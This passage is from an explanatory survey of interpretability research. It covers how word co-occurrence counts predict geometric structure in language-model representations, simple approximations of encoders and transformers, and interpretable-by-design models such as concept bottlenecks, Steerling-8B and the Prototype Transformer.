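Factorising the table gives each month one coordinate per eigenvector, with a size proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. The two largest waves have k = 1, so they complete one cycle a year. Up to a constant, they put month m at (cos 30°m, sin 30°m), which arranges the months in order around a circle.

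Suppose the association halves with every month of distance, so that C is 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Then λ₁ = 1.98 and λ₂ = 0.98, which makes the yearly circle about 1.4 times as large as the half-yearly one. The half-yearly wave goes up and down twice a year, so adding it as a third dimension bends the circle into a saddle, the shape researchers had already seen in language models.

There is also a constant eigenvector, which moves all twelve months together and disappears when we subtract their average.

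Years of history don't wrap around, so the same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve for them. For places on a map, it predicts that the main directions of the representation vary slowly from region to region. It also explains why a linear model can predict a date from these vectors. When the model uses the first r waves, its squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/r for a single scale such as time.

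### How well counts predict a language model's geometry

Karkada and colleagues measured these associations in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia text, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The association between months falls off exponentially with distance, so a formula with very few adjustable numbers gives the whole predicted curve. They compared this curve with word vectors from the same text and with the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters.

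Plots of the three agree closely, both in the shape of the curve and in the tables of similarities between months or years. CKA compares tables of this kind, but Karkada and colleagues show the agreement with Gemma in plots and don't give a score. The theory predicts the number of cycles in each wave and the relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. This is partly because the simple version assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, and the real one has many.

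One exception in the word vectors is that the curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years. Gemma has two other exceptions. Years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have unusually similar vectors, because its tokenizer splits years into single digits. The main direction among its vectors for American states mostly separates names that take up two tokens, such as "New York", from the others. Counts of whole words can't account for either of the Gemma effects.

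Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on text that mentions two months together. They set the association between every pair of months in the table to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and then computed word vectors with 1,000 numbers each. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors nearly matched the original associations. The abstract describes the test as removing every sentence in which two months occur, but the experiment changed the table instead.

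The months' associations with the rest of the vocabulary were enough to put them in order. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". A table with only the months and ten strongly seasonal words also gave the circle, but one with the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. A proof for an idealised vocabulary explains this. The eigenvalues for the seasons grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block of month-to-month entries has only 144 entries.

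This test shows that the geometry of word vectors is robust. It only suggests that the same is true of Gemma, because nobody retrained a language model for the test.

Still, this is some of the best evidence that a simple model can match part of a deep network's representation. The simple model is a factorised table of counts, and the derivation from the counts to the circle is easy to follow. The match covers families of words that lie along a scale or on a map. Earlier work by several of the same researchers used similar reasoning to explain analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Karkada and colleagues note that language models also arrange hierarchical categories geometrically, which the theory doesn't yet explain.

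### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. A symmetry here is any set of changes that leaves the associations unchanged, such as moving every month forward by one. Storan and colleagues proved that each kind of symmetry has its own set of waves, and that the word vectors must consist of those waves. The text determines only the size of each wave.

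The measure of fit was the average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction. For the months, using 17 million words of Wikipedia, the average was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

The second example is music. The 24 major and minor chords have a symmetry that includes moving a piece to another key and exchanging major with minor. In 371 Bach chorales, this symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in how often chords occur near each other. It reduces the table of these frequencies from 300 independent numbers to 19. The theory then predicts that the chord vectors form two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, in the order of the circle of fifths. The match between this prediction and the chord vectors was 0.98.

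The same pattern appears in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a match of 0.91. But Storan and colleagues took the sizes of the waves for that comparison from the transformer's own activity, so the result shows that the transformer's representation has the right symmetry, not that counts fully predict it.

The third example is the night sky. Other researchers had found in 2026 that language models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. If the strength of the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them, their vectors should consist of spherical harmonics, which are for a sphere what sines and cosines are for a circle. The three simplest harmonics give an object's position on the sphere. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the match with the true positions of 188 objects was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled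 objects. Five of the seven models that Storan and colleagues examined also had the more complex harmonics in the predicted order.

Counts gave a much weaker result. Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books for ones in which the associations between objects reflected their positions in the sky. Four books passed, totaling 131,000 words. Vectors from these books matched the true positions at 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would have closed the gap to Mistral. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker because the books were chosen for having counts that reflect the sky. They show that such text exists, but not that Mistral learned the sphere from it. The Wikipedia sample, with 130 times as many words, had no detectable trace of the pattern.

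Storan and colleagues had reason to expect such a symmetry in months, chords and stars, but they acknowledge that most word families probably don't have one.

### Sentence vectors as bags of words

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into one vector. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested how much of a sentence's structure four neural encoders had captured in their vectors.

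McCoy and colleagues trained a much simpler model to reproduce these vectors. It gives each word a vector f and each role, meaning a position in the sentence, a vector r. For each word, it multiplies every number in f by every number in r. It then adds the resulting matrices across the sentence and applies one linear map. Roles can be places counted from the left or right, or positions in a grammatical tree. If all words have the same role, word order no longer matters, and the model reduces to a bag of words, which here is a linear map of the sum of the word vectors.

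They then trained a classifier on the encoder's own vectors and, without retraining it, gave it the imitations. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the classifier gave the same answer for both. The first two columns of figures average three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising paraphrases, and rating how similar two sentences are. The last two columns are for inference, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

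| Encoder | Three tasks, bag of words | Three tasks, best with word order or grammar | Inference, bag of words | Inference, best with word order or grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 77 | 79 | 71 | 77 |
| Stanford sentiment model | 81 | 83 | 49 | 67 |
| SPINN | 74 | 76 | 58 | 76 |
| Skip-thought | 58 | 53 | 37 | 37 |

Adding structure to the bag of words hardly helped on the three simpler tasks, but it helped a great deal on inference for the two encoders that read sentences as grammatical trees. No version imitated Skip-thought well, and its 37% on inference is little better than guessing among three answers.

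The same method gave a very different result for networks trained to memorise and repeat a sequence of up to six digits. A bag-of-digits model approximated them poorly. For a network that read from left to right, a model that counted positions from both ends reproduced the behaviour more than 99% of the time. So these networks learn order when the task requires it, and the sentence encoders' training apparently required little of it. FastText's success at sorting news articles also suggested that some tasks can be done with little information about order.

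McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the encoders' representations are a bag of words plus some incomplete structure. The encoders might instead use a systematic scheme that none of the tested roles describes. The simple model also relied on each encoder, starting from its word vectors and learning from its outputs. All four encoders date from before transformers became dominant, so the percentages may not apply to current language models.

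### N-gram rules and a transformer's predictions

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, ran a comparable test on transformers, using their predictions rather than their internal vectors. He measured how often a rule based on counts picks the same next token as the transformer.

Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens, and it can keep each token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. Given "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly these words in the training text. Another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog", which pools "the tired dog" with "the brown dog". There are 378 such rules.

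Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and one with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. For each prediction on new text, he chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether the rule and the transformer gave the highest probability to the same token.

| Rules available | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
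|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: back off to the longest sequence in the training text | 57% | 44% |
| Best of the plain n-grams | 65% | 53% |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71% | 59% |
| Best of all 378 rules | 79% | 68% |

Only the first row describes a model that someone could use in place of the transformer. In the other rows, Nguyen picks the rule after seeing the transformer's answer, and with hundreds of rules to choose from, some will agree by luck. To check for this, he also measured the distance between the rule's full set of probabilities and the transformer's, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. As he allowed longer contexts, the average distance on TinyStories fell from 0.74 to 0.27, so the richer rules do fit better, but their probabilities still differ substantially from the transformer's.

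Nguyen trained the same transformer five times on reshuffled data and found that when the five versions made similar predictions, a rule usually described those predictions well, even for sequences that were rare in the training text. During training, the transformer's predictions first moved closer to rules with short contexts, then away from them and towards rules with longer contexts. The rules approximated larger transformers about as well as smaller ones, up to 1.4 billion parameters.

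Nguyen calls the rules a description and not an explanation, because they don't determine which rule applies when. How to choose among the rules may be most of what the transformer has learned. A list of 378 rules is easy to read, but the list alone isn't enough to predict what the transformer will do next.

### Computation that depends on context

These approximations have limits that no amount of data can remove. "Ann is taller than Beth" and "Beth is taller than Ann" have the same bag of words, although they contradict each other. A rule that takes seven tokens as input can't use a fact from the previous paragraph. And a word vector made from counts is the same in every sentence.

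Karkada and colleagues give an example of the last limit. "May" is both a month and a verb, which pulls its word vector off the circle. Gemma has the same problem when given the word alone. But in the prompt "The month of the year is May", the vector moves back towards its place on the circle as it passes through the layers. The counts explain where the circle comes from, but not how Gemma uses the rest of the sentence to find the right place on it.

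The same division applies to a question such as which month comes five months after November. Representing the months as a circle makes the answer easy to compute, since adding five months is a turn of 150 degrees, and Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use such structure for addition. But a model still has to read the question and carry out the turn. The recursive feature machine learned to add numbers on a circle without a deep network, but its two input numbers were always in fixed positions and addition was its only task.

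Other researchers gave language models prompts that listed words in the order a random walk visited them on a grid, and the models' vectors for those words came to form the grid. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the models count which words occur near each other in the prompt, then do something like factorising the table of counts. Even if this hypothesis is right, a deep network is still doing the counting.

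None of these studies uses a simple model to reproduce the intermediate steps of a longer chain of reasoning. Nguyen thinks it is intuitively clear that the best language models do more than apply n-gram rules, for example when they write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. He speculates that rules over categories of words might describe more of what these models do, but nobody has yet written down such rules.

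## Models built to be interpretable

Rules and word counts can describe much of what a transformer does, but only after someone has trained it. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should train a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. She also gave a general reason to expect that accurate readable models exist, even for tasks where nobody has found one yet.

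### The Rashomon set

Her reason concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. If L(f) is the error of model f and L* is the lowest error that any model reaches, the set for a tolerance ε is

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Suppose the best model of some hospital records is wrong about 10% of patients. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model that is wrong about at most 11%. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

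Hospital records don't fully determine what happens to a patient, so many different models predict about equally well. Rudin argued that a large set of accurate models often includes a simple one, so people should look for one before settling for an opaque model. Semenova and colleagues found in 2022 that these sets are large in practice and contain models with quite different structures, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

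The same fact makes it harder to explain networks after training. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can have opposite explanations for the same prediction. For example, a patient's age may count towards a diagnosis in one model and against it in the other. An explanation may therefore depend on which network happened to result from training.

The weak step in Rudin's argument is the inference that a large Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well, is likely to contain a simple model. Telgarsky's sawtooth function shows that it may not, because infinitely many deep networks fit the function almost perfectly but no shallow model of a reasonable size does.

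For tabular data, using an interpretable model often seems sound. On some datasets, which Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded from their study, a linear model does nearly as well as other models, and a linear model with a few meaningful columns is about as readable as a model can be.

### From columns to pixels

Additive models show what goes wrong with images. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of readable designs, describe a version that adds a term for each pair of inputs to the usual curves:

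F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can plot every term. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs, and a doctor might well want to see how age and blood pressure interact. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs and 4.7 million pairs, and a plot for the brightness of two pixels would be meaningless to people. Applying Rudin's argument to photographs and sentences therefore requires something that first computes quantities people understand.

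Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are designed to learn representations using parts that people can read. They apply a curve to each input, add up the results, apply further curves to the sums, and can repeat this over several layers. People can plot each curve and sometimes simplify the whole network to a short equation. But in a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues, cited by Gao and colleagues, these networks often needed much more computation, trained less stably and were less accurate than ordinary networks as the network or the number of inputs grew.

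### Concept bottlenecks

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2020. In their concept bottleneck model, a deep network reads the input but may only report on a fixed list of named concepts, and a second, usually simple model predicts the answer from this report:

input → concepts → answer

A bird classifier might first estimate whether the bird has a yellow wing, a hooked beak and other attributes, then score each species with a weighted sum of those estimates. Training needs labels for the attributes as well as the species. A birdwatcher who sees that the network has mistaken a black wing for a yellow one can correct that estimate and get a new answer.

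Gao and colleagues conclude that strict bottlenecks like this one often lose accuracy because the list of attributes is incomplete. If two species share every listed attribute and differ only in the shape of the tail, the second model can't tell them apart, even if the deep network can.

Training can defeat the purpose of the restriction. The network outputs a number for each concept, and small differences in that number can carry other information, a problem called concept leakage. The network might output 0.81 for "yellow wing" when the tail is long and 0.83 when it is short. The second model can then separate the two species, but the reader sees only that both have yellow wings. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable that people have labelled "sports" but that also encodes gender. Its effect on the output is easy to calculate, but the label describes only part of what the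 variable encodes.

Later designs added unnamed variables that carry the missing information to the second model alongside the concepts. This recovers accuracy, but the reader no longer sees everything that affects the answer. If the unnamed variables carry most of the information, the named concepts explain little of the answer.

### Steerling-8B

The largest test of this idea for language is Steerling-8B, a transformer from the company Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. It generates text by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens, in any order within a block. A module between the last layer and the output scores divides each prediction among 33,732 named concepts, 101,196 unnamed ones and a residual.

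Nobody could write such a list by hand, so Madsen and colleagues had a language model with 24 billion parameters tag 44 million short passages, which gave about 500 million tags. They grouped similar tags into concepts, then trained a smaller network to label the whole training text of more than a trillion tokens.

In a test of the names, people saw the words most characteristic of a concept and rated how well various names fitted them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names that other people had written averaged 3.50, and the closest decoys averaged 2.72. This was a pilot with 205 ratings of the automatic names, so it supports the naming method more than any individual name.

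For each token, the last transformer layer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. The module estimates how strongly each named concept i is present, as a number kᵢ between 0 and 1, and does the same for each unnamed concept j with uⱼ. Each concept also has a learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. Together they rebuild the hidden state:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The residual ε is whatever the concepts miss. The score for an output word y is the dot product of h with that word's vector W, so it splits in the same way:

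score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W) + ε · W

If a concept for publishing has a strength of 0.5 and its vector has a dot product of 4 with the vector for "journal", the concept adds 2 to the score of "journal". The finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones for each prediction, so a full account of one token still has up to 160 entries and a residual.

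The three parts always add up exactly because ε is defined as the remainder, so they would still add up if someone shuffled all the names. Whether the names fit, and whether the named concepts matter, therefore depends on training.

Madsen and colleagues add three terms to the usual training objective. One rewards the module for detecting the right concepts. The labels give the concepts in a passage but not the tokens that express them, so the module combines its estimates into the probability that concept i occurs at least once:

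P = 1 − Π (1 − kᵢ)

with one factor for each masked token in the passage. Estimates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. Another term trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce the part of h that the correct named concepts leave over, and the last penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. The residual also goes through dropout during training, which discourages the model from relying on it.

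To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced some of the module's estimates with the correct labels during training, so that the later computation can't rely on information hidden in the estimates. They tested the effect on models of about 1.5 billion parameters, using a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how well the words that each concept promotes match the concept's name. The rating rose to about 3.7 when training kept using the correct labels half of the time, but stalled near 2.6 when training phased them out completely. Accuracy was the same in both cases, so a developer who watched only accuracy wouldn't have noticed that the names fit less well without the labels.

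### The share that runs through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction the concepts account for:

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

Each term is the size of that part's contribution to the output word's score. The combined share of named and unnamed concepts averaged 87.6% after the main training and 89.3% after the model had learned to follow instructions. These figures are only an upper limit on the share of named concepts. For example, if the named part contributes 1, the unnamed part 7 and the residual 1, the combined share is 89%, but the named share is only 11%.

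The unnamed concepts learn to reproduce whatever the named ones miss, so the combined share can be high even if the named concepts contribute little. In another test at the smaller size, Madsen and colleagues compressed the vectors of the unnamed concepts to save memory, and the combined share fell from about 90% to about 80%. The unnamed concepts therefore seem to account for a good deal of the combined share.

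The use of absolute values is also a problem. If the named part adds 5 to a score and the unnamed part subtracts 5, the two cancel. A residual that adds 2 then accounts for the entire final score, but the formula still assigns 83% to the concepts.

The residual may be less important than this example suggests. According to Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), removing it from the trained model has only a small effect on several standard tests. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described a module with no residual, but when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model that way, it picked the right ending for a short text about 31% of the time, compared with 36% for a model with a residual. Guessing among the four endings scores 25%, so training without the residual removed almost half of the advantage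 over guessing.

Adding a named concept's vector to the hidden state while the model writes directly tests whether that concept influences the output. After pre-training, about a third of the concepts the team tried never became active, however strongly the team added their vectors. The team then trained the model to respond to these additions. A language model scored the resulting texts from 0 to 2, both for how clearly they expressed the concept and for quality.

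| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the vector, before the special training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding the vector, after the special training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The vectors affect what the model writes more strongly than a prompt does, but the text is worse. Instruction training also seems to have made the two kinds of concept less distinct. The measure of correlation between the named and unnamed parts, which should be low, rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

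A post on the forum site GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even though the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The results in the table count against the strongest form of this objection, but they and all the other measurements of Steerling-8B given here come from Guide Labs. The post has no measurements of its own. Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

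### The cost in accuracy

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, all trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and six for the instruction-following versions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
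| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs describes the base model of Steerling-8B as within about 10% of its peers on average. That is fair, since the model scores 11% below the six peers' mean of 57.8. But it scores 23% below the best of them, and the instruction-following version scores 26% below the mean of its five peers. Those peers date from 2023 to 2025, so the gap to the strongest models of 2026 is much larger.

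These gaps don't show how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable, because the models differ in too many other ways. Steerling-8B was trained with less computation, and its main training included little mathematics and code. Its developers also masked too much of the text in the later part of that training, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by about a quarter from its peak. Further training on better data repaired some of the damage.

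A fairer test compares models that differ only in the concept module. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary language models and models like Steerling at several sizes, each with and without the module. As computation increased, the loss fell at least as fast with the module as without it. Their fitted curves imply that ten times the computation lowers the loss of an ordinary language model by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. The difference is probably an artefact of using the same number of concepts at every size. The module held 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B, and this put the smallest model at a disadvantage that larger models didn't have.

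Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small, constant loss at any given amount of computation. The paired experiments support this, but only up to about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for the models without the module. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²², several hundred times as many, and no model without the module was trained on the same data for comparison. The loss also shrinks partly because the list of concepts stays fixed while the model grows. Guide Labs hopes to use millions of concepts, which would make the module a larger part of the model again.

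In their survey, Gao and colleagues describe a severe trade-off in the past, when models that were transparent by construction usually couldn't handle complex language tasks. They still expect some loss of performance from forcing representations to match human concepts, but they think recent designs can remain competitive. Guide Labs' results fit that view, since its design keeps the unnamed concepts and the residual that a strict bottleneck would remove.

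### Prototypes and sparse weights

Other designs make the inside of the transformer more readable instead of adding a module at the end. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replaced attention in every layer. Each layer has 32 learned vectors, called prototypes, and each prototype controls a channel. Every token j sends a share sₖ(j) of its information to channel k, according to its similarity to that prototype. For the token at position i, the channel holds an average over all earlier tokens:

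mₖ(i) = Σⱼ βₖ^(i−j) sₖ(j) V(xⱼ) / Σⱼ βₖ^(i−j) sₖ(j)

Here V is a linear map, and βₖ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the weight of earlier tokens decays in the channel. The weight of a token four places back is multiplied by 1/16 when βₖ = 0.5 and by 0.96 when βₖ = 0.99. Token i then reads from the channels according to its own similarity to their prototypes.

Averaging blurs unrelated meanings that share a channel, so training favours prototypes that specialise. After training, Yordanov and colleagues found prototypes that people could name, such as one for "woman". They could also change specific behaviours by intervening on selected prototypes, with little effect on perplexity.

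With twelve layers, the Prototype Transformer had a perplexity of 29.5, 14% worse than the 25.8 of an ordinary transformer with the same dimensions. A language model nevertheless judged the Prototype Transformer's writing samples to be better. The Prototype Transformer handles long contexts less well, because all the information a token receives about the earlier text has to pass through 32 averages. A smaller version's perplexity was 15% worse than the ordinary transformer's with a context of 256 tokens and 34% worse with 2,048. Doubling the width of the layers removed more than half of the gap at 2,048 tokens. These models are very small by current standards, so the gap for a large one is unknown.

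Weight-sparse transformers keep attention but set most of the network's weights to zero during training. Each unit then has few connections, so a researcher can trace a computation by following them. Gao and colleagues warn that strong sparsity can make training harder and limit what a network can express. After training, people have to work out what the parts mean, as they do with prototypes, whereas Steerling's named concepts have their meanings in advance.

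### The deep layers that remain

These language models are all deep, and none relies on hand-designed features. Steerling-8B has 32 transformer layers before its concept module, and the Prototype Transformer keeps an ordinary transformer's stack of layers, replacing only the attention. Their results show that a deep network can keep most of its accuracy when its developers make part of it readable, but they are little evidence about whether a simple model could learn the same representations.

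In Steerling-8B, only the last step is readable. A reader can see that a legal concept raised the score of the word "court", but not how the 32 layers got from the preceding text to that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The named concepts also came from deep networks, since one language model proposed the tags and another network labelled the training text.

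Backpack language models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, separate the simple part of the model from the deep part especially clearly. Each word has several vectors for its different senses, and the model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. A word such as "May" could have one vector for the month and another for the verb. The vectors are the same in every sentence, so people can inspect them one at a time. But a deep transformer computes the weights, which determine how much each sense counts in a particular sentence.

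Rudin's proposal for high-stakes decisions requires more than a concept bottleneck provides. A doctor who uses a decision tree can check every step from the patient's measurements to the prediction. With a concept bottleneck for X-rays, the doctor can check how the prediction follows from "bone spur" and "narrowed joint", and can overrule either finding after looking at the image. But if the network reports a bone spur that the doctor can't see, the doctor can't check how it reached that finding.
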